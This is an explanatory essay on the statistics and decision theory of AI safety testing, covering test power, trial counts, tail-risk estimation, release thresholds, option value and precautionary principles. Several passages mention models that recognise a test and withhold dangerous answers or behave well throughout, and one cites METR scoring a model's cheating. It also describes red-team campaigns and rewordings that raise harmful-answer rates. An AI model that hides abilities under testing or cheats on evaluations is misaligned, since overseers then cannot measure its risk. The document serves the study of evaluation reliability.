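Repeating a weak test helps if each attempt has a fresh chance of finding the danger. Five independent clean results from the test with a power of 0.3 would reduce the probability of danger to about 5%. If the test misses the danger for the same reason every time, such as poor software tools, the probability stays at 15.6% however often the developer repeats the test.

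A test that often catches dangerous models still proves little if it flags safe ones almost as often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares attack campaigns, in which an expert probes a model repeatedly and adapts to its answers. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign reduces the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed campaign doesn't change the odds. Readers therefore can't interpret a failed campaign if the developer reports only how often attacks succeed against dangerous models and not how often they succeed against safe ones.

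The same paper ties the evidence required to how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are below 1 to 100. If the initial probability of danger is 20% and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a single clean result would lower the odds that far only if the test had a power of about 96%.

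### Why nobody knows the power

To measure a test's power, a tester needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. The tester runs the same procedure on this model and counts how often it detects the ability. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

Even a reported detection rate may not carry over to the new model. A developer might measure the rate on a reference model trained to answer dangerous questions, which may answer them more readily than a model that has learnt to withhold the answers. If the new model recognises the test and withholds its answers, the rate measured on the reference model will be too high for the new one.

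A test's power also depends on the tester's skill and tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone relying on the first result would have greatly underestimated the model's ability and could not have detected the mistake from that result alone.

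Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests of this kind cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. Their example supports only the narrower claim that one test was poor, since a tester with a good positive control would know more. They accept that the problem is easier when the concern is misuse by people, because testers then only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the ability. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges more broadly that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

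### A formal test for absence

Many studies report no significant effect, which is an easy result to get with a small sample. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The tester chooses a threshold *p*₀, the success rate at which the capability would matter, and runs *n* independent trials. The tester then checks whether the number of successes, *k*, is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below *p*₀.

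In a one-sided test of this kind, the tester starts by assuming that the true rate is at least *p*₀. They reject that assumption only if the probability of seeing *k* or fewer successes at a rate of *p*₀ is low, conventionally 5% or less. With no successes, this is the rule of three. To reject a true rate of 1% or more, the tester needs 299 trials with no successes, 473 with one, or 628 with two. A study with fewer than 299 trials therefore can't show by this standard that a model's rate is below 1%, even if it records no successes.

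Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide a sequential procedure, in which the tester checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. They report that it gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. To see where the saving comes from, suppose a tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. A fixed-length test needs 628 trials. The standard sequential method can stop after about 325 if none succeeds, and each success adds about 255 more.

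Testing for many abilities requires a further correction. If a tester checks 20 dangerous abilities and allows a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model on each, the chance of at least one wrong clearance can be much higher than 5%. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 5% by the number of abilities. With 20 abilities and a threshold of 1%, the tester then needs about 600 clean trials per ability instead of about 300.

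Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability included too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Fifty trials without a success, for example, are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 6%. This finding does not show that the models were dangerous.

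The calculation does not establish which threshold to choose, and the companies' weapons thresholds contain no number to use. A success rate that looks low may still be too high if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, although the attacker must still recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

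*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found a similar weakness in comparisons between models. Of eight widely used sets of safety tests, none had more than a 59% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% between one model and the next, and the weakest had a 15% chance. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance. These figures depend on assumed failure rates, but they show why a company may have enough evidence to say that a model fails less than 1% of the time, but not that it is safer than the last one.

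### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

Counting failures wastes information. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying the next time. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure that chance directly.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used an AI model to write many requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. For each request, they calculated the probability that the model under test would give a particular harmful answer. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample to show how the highest values rise as the sample grows, and extended the line to a much larger number of requests.

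Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 requests, based on 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In tests of the single most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Such forecasts can help a developer decide where to look for trouble, but they are a weak basis for a guarantee, because a risk forecast at 1 in 100,000 could really be 1 in 10,000. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas language models in public use handle billions of requests a day.

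Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then sampled answers from the altered version and corrected for the alteration to estimate the original model's harmful rate. Suppose the altered version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely from it as from the original. The original's harmful rate is then 0.5 divided by 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

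Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model sometimes gives. When one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so most outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model. It also relies on another model to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested only small models giving single replies without written reasoning, although they explain how others could extend the method. The method remains unproven for an agent that does something harmful after hours of work.

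### Independence and conditions of use

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but test writers often produce prompts by varying a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. For 300 prompts, with 25 per template and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 trials then count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

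The same problem arises when a tester adapts to the model's answers. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. In the extreme case, a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout. The clean results then all have the same cause, so 300,000 of them may provide little more information than one.

The calculations also assume that people will use the model as the testers did. If every test prompt is in English and the model fails only in Welsh, a perfect test record places no limit on its failure rate in Wales. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This does not show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, which their designers were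 trying to imitate. To check that, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and the paper's author knows of none.

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. The worst of its 25 rewordings had a 28% chance. The researchers could still predict the risk for new requests, but they drew these from the same collection of reworded requests as the ones they had measured. Jones and colleagues similarly assume that new requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and they point out that real attackers may adapt to the model.

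Software engineers have long known that a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it runs. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed. The conservative response is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the last repair. A developer that applied this rule to an AI model would have to restart the count after each retraining.

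## How should one choose when no more information can be had?

In the earlier example, a clean result from the stronger test (power 0.7) reduced the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 7.3%, while a clean result from the weaker one (power 0.3) reduced it to 15.6%. Whether either figure is low enough depends on how much good the model would do if it is safe and how much harm if it isn't.

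### The break-even probability

The usual method is to choose the option with the highest expected value. For each option, one multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Let *B* be the gain from releasing a safe model and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one, both compared with holding the model back, which counts as zero. If *p* is the probability of danger, release is worth

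(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

This is more than zero when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, so that *B* = 1 and *L* = 9. The threshold is then a 10% probability that the model is dangerous. Release is worth +0.27 at 7.3%, so the developer should go ahead, but −0.56 at 15.6%, so the developer should hold the model back.

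Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applies the same method to a skater deciding whether to trust the ice on a lake. Choosing between two actions requires only ratios, so the skater needs to know how many afternoons of skating would make up for one soaking, but doesn't need a separate value for each. The developer's threshold also depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. If the loss is 5 instead of 9, the threshold rises to 16.7% and a clean result from the weaker test is good enough. If the loss is 99, the threshold falls to 1% and neither test's clean result is good enough.

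The decision also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A company earns the revenue from a release but would probably bear only part of the loss from a disaster. If it receives the whole gain and bears a third of the loss, its own threshold is a 25% probability of danger. At 20%, it could therefore expect to profit even from releasing the model without any test, although it would still expect to gain more by testing first.

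### What another test would be worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. It equals the expected value of the best choice with the information minus the expected value of the best choice without it.

With no test, the developer in the example should hold the model back, because releasing it at a 20% probability of danger is worth −1. If the developer can run the stronger test, which wrongly flags 5% of safe models, then out of 1,000 models, 760 safe ones and 60 dangerous ones pass. Releasing those that pass gains 760 and loses 540, which leaves 220, or 0.22 per model. The developer holds back the flagged models, which contribute nothing, so the stronger test is worth 0.22 per model.

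With the weaker test, 760 safe and 140 dangerous models pass. Releasing them would bring a gain of 760 and a loss of 1,260, so the developer should withhold a model whether its result is clean or bad. Because neither result would change that choice, the test is worth nothing, even though it changes the probability that a model is dangerous.

A test that is worthless on its own can still be useful in combination with others. If the developer can run the weaker test three times, with an independent chance of finding the danger each time, three clean results reduce the probability of danger to about 9.1%, just below the threshold. The three runs together are worth about 0.07.

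No test can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 0.80 in this example because it would let the developer release the 800 safe models and none of the others. The developer should therefore spend no more than that, in money or delay, on any evidence. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) notes that information is not worth acquiring if it costs more than its expected value. This may be true of some of the evidence that developers lack, in which case they need not regret lacking it. A study that would settle whether to release is worth much more, so a developer should be slower to accept that it cannot be done.

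### Adding a restricted release

Jeffrey observes that a skater cannot arrange to fall in only part way if the ice breaks. A developer can often reduce the possible loss by limiting who may use a model or what they may do with it. Suppose a restricted release brings a gain of 0.4 if the model is safe and a loss of 1.5 if it is dangerous. The three options compare as follows.

| Option | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Expected value at 7.3% | Expected value at 15.6% |
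|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +1 | −9 | +0.27 | −0.56 |
| Restricted release | +0.4 | −1.5 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The restricted release is the best choice after a clean result from the weaker test, and full release is best by a narrow margin after a clean result from the stronger one. Having the restricted option lowers the threshold for full release from 10% to about 7.4%, because full release must now beat a better alternative than holding back. A developer that compares only full release with holding back can therefore withhold a model that it could have offered under restrictions, or fully release one that it should have restricted.

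The extra option also gives the weaker test some value. Before any test, when the probability of danger is 20%, the restricted release is worth +0.02, so the developer should choose it. A bad result from the weaker test would raise that probability to 60%, and the developer would then hold back. Because the test can now change the choice, it is worth about 0.07. So one can't judge whether a test is worth running without first listing what the developer might do afterwards.

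The case for the restricted release depends on its safeguards, which in this example prevent five-sixths of the harm. At a 15.6% probability of danger, the restricted release is better than holding back only if the loss stays below about 2.2. If users can get around the restrictions and the loss is close to 9, the developer accepts most of the danger for less than half of the benefit.

### How the cost of error gets into the evidence

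So far, we have taken the probability from the tests and the values from somewhere else. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether the two can be separated. They call the problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments. They accept and reject hypotheses, and no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it would not set off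 an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered whether they had framed the question this way at all.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose a laboratory tests samples from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The evidence may be strong enough for a vet to vaccinate a monkey but too weak for a doctor to vaccinate a child. Declaring the batch either safe or unsafe would then be wrong for one of them, so the laboratory should state the probability that the batch is safe and let each of them decide.

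By this argument, AI testers should report the probability that a model is dangerous and leave the release decision to someone else. A model may be safe enough for 20 vetted hospitals but not for the public, so a single verdict of "safe" cannot serve both decisions.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who announces that the probability is 7% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 7%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how strongly given evidence supports a hypothesis.

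Douglas makes a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She shows that scientists make choices with foreseeable consequences long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is the pollutant dioxin. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 count, at the paper industry's request, could not agree on how to classify some slides and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that count.

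A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer and exposes the public. Classifying them all as malignant will raise some false alarms, making dioxin look more dangerous and costing industry money. Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would normally help, but the livers of rats on the higher doses showed other damage that revealed which ones had been dosed. The tumour rate that a regulator received depended on a choice by the pathologists that the regulator could not see.

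METR had to make the same kind of choice about how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. It published its results under each scoring rule, so readers could see how much the results depended on that choice.

Testers make a similar choice when they set a pass mark, and the better mark depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the developer in the example can mark the stronger test more strictly, so that it catches 90% of dangerous models instead of 70% but wrongly flags 30% of safe ones instead of 5%. With strict marking, 560 safe models and 20 dangerous ones pass. If each dangerous model released means a loss of 9, the test is worth 0.38 per model with strict marking and 0.22 with lenient marking. If the loss were only 1, lenient marking would be better, at 0.70 per model compared with 0.54.

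Better tests would reduce both kinds of error at once, but Douglas notes that they can be expensive. A two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million, and with 50 rats in each group it could not detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer. While such limits remain, someone has to choose which error to risk more often.

### The value of keeping the choice open

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but it can hold a model back this year and still release it next year. That is a reason to prefer the choice one can undo, though it may not always be a sufficient one.

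Two papers made this idea precise. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to develop land or preserve it, when development is irreversible and people may later learn more about its consequences. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

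They go wrong because they ignore their own ability to react to news. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares two ways of valuing a delay. If the planner will learn the truth before the later choice, the delay is worth the average of the best choices, E[max(*R*, *H*)], where *R* is the value of going ahead later and *H* the value of holding back. If the planner will learn nothing, it is worth only the best of the averages, max(E[*R*], E[*H*]). The difference is the option value:

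option value = E[max(*R*, *H*)] − max(E[*R*], E[*H*]).

It is never negative, because a person who learns the truth can always ignore it and do no worse than before.

Suppose a clean result from the stronger test has left the probability of danger at 7.3%, and the developer is considering a permanent full release. Releasing now is worth 0.27. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit of releasing a safe model from 1 to 0.8. If the developer will know for certain by then whether the model is dangerous, it can avoid releasing a dangerous one, and waiting is worth 0.74. If it will learn nothing, waiting and then releasing is worth 0.08. The difference between these two values, 0.66, is the option value. It makes waiting much better than releasing now, even though the probability of danger is already below the threshold.

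If the developer has no prospect of learning more, the option value of waiting is zero and it should release at once, since it would only lose 0.19 by delaying. Otherwise, in this example, waiting is better if there is more than about a 28% chance that the developer will know the truth within the year. The chance may well be that high if a decisive study is under way, but not if the developer's only hope is a study that no ethics board will approve.

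Waiting can also reduce *L* without revealing whether the model is dangerous. The developer may use the year to improve its safeguards, or hospitals and software companies may use it to prepare for the model. These benefits can justify a delay even when the option value is zero, but the developer should then be able to name the safeguard it is working on.

Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility alone does not make an action wrong. Irreversibility reduces the expected benefit of acting, which one must still weigh against the losses from waiting. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. The option to release a model later is worth less if a rival will have released a similar one by then.

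The argument changes if the only way to learn is to go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an oil company that cannot find out whether there is oil under the sea floor without drilling a well. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for some development now. They considered this uncommon in environmental decisions, where biologists can usually study a forest without anyone cutting it down. It is probably more common with AI, since some risks appear only in use, and a restricted release could then serve the same purpose as an exploratory well. Cases vary in how much a developer can learn from a small release and whether it can withdraw the model before serious harm occurs.

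### Which numbers are guesses

Every calculation so far has used numbers that no developer knows. The 20% and the share of dangerous models that each test catches are both assumptions. Nobody has observed the loss from a catastrophic release, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how many cured patients would make up for it.

Small changes to these guesses can reverse the choice. If the probability of danger was 12% before testing, a clean result from the weaker test reduces it to 9.1%, and full release is better than holding back. If it was 20%, the same result reduces it only to 15.6%, and full release is no longer better. A developer that wants to release can therefore justify doing so by assuming a lower initial probability, without changing the test results or the threshold.

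Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk threshold states how likely a harm of a given size may be before a developer must do more to prevent it. They consider risk thresholds better founded than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm itself. But they describe estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable and warn that a risk threshold may tempt companies to produce low estimates.

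This avoids false precision, but whoever sets a capability threshold must still guess how much harm the capability would lead to. Koessler and colleagues also list value judgments that estimates cannot settle, such as how to weigh harms against benefits and how much safety measures should be allowed to cost. They consider governments the most legitimate bodies to make these judgments. This seems right, since a company bears only part of the loss, but a government would then need estimates from someone who does not gain from a low figure.

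Srivastava and Sah let each organisation set its own confidence threshold, and say that a developer whose evidence falls short of it can postpone the decision or compensate with other controls. If confidence means the probability that the model is safe, the formula above gives a threshold of *L*/(*B* + *L*), or 90% in the example.

One can also test how much the guesses affect the choice. In the example, restricted release is better than withholding the model whenever the probability of danger is below about 21%, so someone who estimates 5% and someone who estimates 18% can agree that the developer need not withhold it. They need to settle their disagreement only if the developer wants to release the model fully.

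### Rules that need no probability

Some statisticians hold that in many cases no probability is justified, not even the 50% that would treat danger and safety as equally likely. The mathematician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for such cases, now usually called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcomes are −9 for full release, −1.5 for restricted release and 0 for holding back, so a developer that follows the rule holds back.

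Jeffrey objected that a person who follows this rule must treat nature as a malicious opponent. Wald had shown that the rule usually leads to the same choice as assuming the least favourable probabilities. But those probabilities depend on what a person stands to lose, so people with opposite interests would have to make opposite assumptions about the same world. Jeffrey accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but regretted that nobody had explained when it is.

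Maximin also considers only the worst case. A developer that followed it would withhold a cure for cancer to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a minor loss. And the rule favours caution only if holding back is safe. Suppose that without the model, hospitals might suffer a cyberattack that would cause a loss of 10. Holding back then has the worst possible outcome, so a developer that follows maximin chooses the restricted release.

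Minimax regret, a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, takes missed benefits into account. Regret is the difference between the result of one's choice and the result the best choice would have given in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If the model is safe, the regrets are 0 for full release, 0.6 for restricted release and 1 for holding back. If it is dangerous, they are 9, 1.5 and 0. The greatest possible regret is therefore 9 for full release, 1.5 for restricted release and 1 for holding back, so a developer following this rule also holds back.

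The margin is small enough that better safeguards could change the choice. If they reduced the loss from a restricted release to 0.9, its greatest regret would also be 0.9, and the developer should choose it. This sensitivity to safeguards is an advantage over maximin, which would have the developer hold back unless safeguards removed the loss entirely.

A stranger defect of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also publish the model's weights, for a gain of 2 if the model is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. Publishing has the greatest possible regret, 30, so the developer rejects it. But because the best possible gain from a safe model is now 2, the greatest regret from holding back rises to 2, while the greatest regret from the restricted release rises only to 1.6. The developer therefore switches from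 holding back to the restricted release because of an option it has ruled out. This means that anyone who draws up the list of options can influence the decision.

### Looking for a choice that survives many assumptions

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a different approach to deep uncertainty, which became known as robust decision-making. It was developed at RAND, an American research organisation. The analyst uses a computer to calculate how each option performs under many combinations of assumptions, and finds the combinations that make a promising option fail. The analyst then tries to redesign the option so that it fails less often, and repeats the process. The aim is an option that does reasonably well in most of the futures considered, even if it is the best in few of them.

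A very small version can be worked out by hand, using three probabilities of danger (5%, 15% and 20%) and three losses from full release (3, 9 and 30), for nine combinations. Full release beats holding back in four. A restricted release that brings a gain of 0.4, with safeguards that prevent five-sixths of the loss, beats holding back in seven. It does worse only when the loss is 30 and the probability is 15% or 20%. If the safeguards prevent only half of the loss, it beats holding back in four, the same number as full release.

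The developer can use the exercise to decide where to direct its remaining effort. It may never learn the probability of danger, but it can have people attack the safeguards and measure how often the attacks succeed. If the safeguards are weak, the developer can strengthen them and run the calculation again.

The method still requires judgment. Someone chose the nine combinations, and the restricted release would have looked worse if more of them had included a loss of 30. Counting the cases in which an option succeeds gives every case equal weight, which in effect assigns them equal probabilities that no one has defended. The analyst must also decide whether an option is acceptable if it succeeds in seven of the nine cases but ends in catastrophe in the other two.

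### Losses without a known limit

In the example, a dangerous model always causes a loss of 9. In reality, it might do almost no damage or kill millions of people, and the average loss can depend mainly on the rarest outcomes.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a loss of 10, a 1 in 100 chance of a loss of 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as one includes larger disasters. A distribution like this has a fat tail. If the chances fell faster, to 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and so on, the same disasters would add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would never exceed about 0.11.

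The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ignorance can produce a fat tail. People who have seen few outcomes don't know how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for this means assigning a higher probability to extreme disasters. He combined such a tail with the common assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, which implies that society should be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk. Weitzman did not recommend this. He concluded that one must cap the worst loss used in the calculation, and that the result may depend on the cap chosen.

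In the fat-tailed example, if the developer ignores losses above a billion, the expected loss from a dangerous model is 9 and the threshold is 10%. If it includes losses up to ten trillion, the expected loss is 13 and the threshold falls to 7.1%. The clean result from the stronger test left a 7.3% probability that the model is dangerous, which justifies full release under the first limit but not the second. The test results are the same in both cases, and no experiment could show which limit is correct.

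William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), argued that Weitzman's result holds only under restrictive conditions, because it requires both a sufficiently fat tail and an unlimited loss of welfare. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), showed that the fatness of the tail matters much less if the possible loss of welfare is limited, and that a thin tail can also justify strong measures. He added that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes, and society cannot spend most of its income on preventing each of them.

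These objections weaken the claim that a possible catastrophe should outweigh everything else. Even so, when data are scarce, a developer should not base *L* on the damage it considers most likely, since much of the expected loss may come from outcomes it has never seen. The loss from withholding a model may also have a fat tail, since the model might have helped to stop a pandemic. If both losses are infinite, the developer cannot subtract one from the other, so it must set a limit for each and justify both limits.

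## Should missing evidence count against release or against restriction?

When people cannot agree on how likely a danger is or how bad it would be, they often argue about who has to prove their case. This matters a great deal when the evidence is as inconclusive as the harmless-virus trial, whose results were too imprecise to prove either that language models help beginners or that the help is small. Whoever bears the burden of proof cannot meet it with this trial, whether that is critics trying to stop a release or the developer trying to justify it.

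If people agreed on the probability and the values, the threshold *B*/(*B* + *L*) would settle the choice and they would not need a burden of proof. When they disagree, the side that bears the burden usually loses.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty about serious harm is no reason to withhold protective measures. The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government can still reject a measure because it costs too much. Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

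In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger form of the precautionary principle at a meeting in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and calls for an open process that examines every alternative, including no action.

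The answer depends largely on what the proponent has to prove. A developer can prove that it ran 3,000 tests without a failure, but by the rule of three it can never prove that the failure rate is zero. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) lists four versions of the principle that Richard Stewart distinguished. The last column of the table applies each version to an AI model whose danger is uncertain.

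| Version | Rule | Applied to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A government may regulate the model but need not |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which harm has appeared or seems likely | The developer stops some way short of the capability threshold |
| Best available technology | Use the best protective technology unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | The developer releases the model with the strongest safeguards available |
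| Prohibition | Do not proceed unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | The developer holds the model back |

Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 resembled the best-available-technology version because it required stronger safeguards but still allowed release. Two rules can therefore place the same burden of proof on a developer but have very different consequences if the developer fails to meet it.

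### Does the strong form forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. He calls it a truism, but a useful one against people who demand certainty before they act. He objects to the strong form because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

One reason is that precautions deprive people of benefits. Requiring long tests of new drugs protects patients from side effects, but some patients may die waiting for a drug that works. Precautions can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. In 2001, the American government considered cutting the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives, or roughly $2 million to $40 million per life. But the head of the Environmental Protection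 Agency feared that the cost would close some local water companies and leave people to dig wells with far more arsenic in them. A rule against any activity that might cause harm would then forbid both the old limit and the new one.

Requiring a minimum standard of evidence does not solve the problem, because the harm from a precaution may meet that standard too. The philosopher Steel concedes this in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* and offers a different reply. He divides any precautionary rule into three adjustable parts: how much evidence of harm it requires, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution to take. He also requires the precaution to be proportional to the threat, which involves two tests. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first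 test.

Suppose a developer adopts the rule "if an action could possibly lead to catastrophe, do not take it". The rule forbids releasing the model, because someone might misuse it. It also forbids withholding the model, because hospitals might then suffer an attack that the model would have helped to prevent. The rule therefore fails the consistency test, and the developer needs a rule that is harder to trigger. Steel favours one that applies only when an activity could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism, and that calls for phasing out or significantly restricting the activity. If the developer can trace a plausible path from release to an epidemic, but none from withholding to anything comparable, it can restrict the model without breaking the same rule. And if admitting only vetted users would prevent the epidemic as well as withholding the model would, vetted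 access is the more efficient choice.

Steel's tests answer the charge of incoherence, but they help little when both options could plausibly lead to catastrophe. The developer could keep demanding stronger evidence until only one danger met the standard, but that would favour action against whichever danger researchers had studied more, which may not be the greater one.

Some defenders of precaution argue instead that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that this cannot justify regulation, since a government that restricts something is also acting and may cause harm by doing so. His reply applies less to a developer that withholds its own model, because the developer is only refraining from acting. The duty not to harm others therefore supports the developer's caution more directly than it supports a state ban.

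Sunstein and Steel are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Sunstein would match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* likewise treats precaution as a matter of degree. The remaining dispute is whether caution may ever override a weighing of costs and benefits. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* counts Steel among those who think it sometimes may, and raises problems for all their views.

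### Risks that nobody can recover from

The most forceful argument for overriding cost-benefit analysis concerns ruin, meaning total and irreversible harm such as human extinction. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve the precautionary principle for such threats and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. They recommend ordinary risk management for harms that stay local.

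They reason that a gambler who keeps staking everything will eventually lose it all, however safe each bet looks. If each bet carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* bets is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. The chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 bets and 95% after 30,000. If twelve AI developers each released four models a year at this risk, the chance of ruin within a decade would be about 4.7%, but a developer considering a single release would see a risk of only 0.01%.

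This argument assumes that the risk does not shrink. If developers could halve it after every release, the total risk over all future releases would never exceed 1 in 5,000. People who expect safety methods to improve quickly can therefore accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion.

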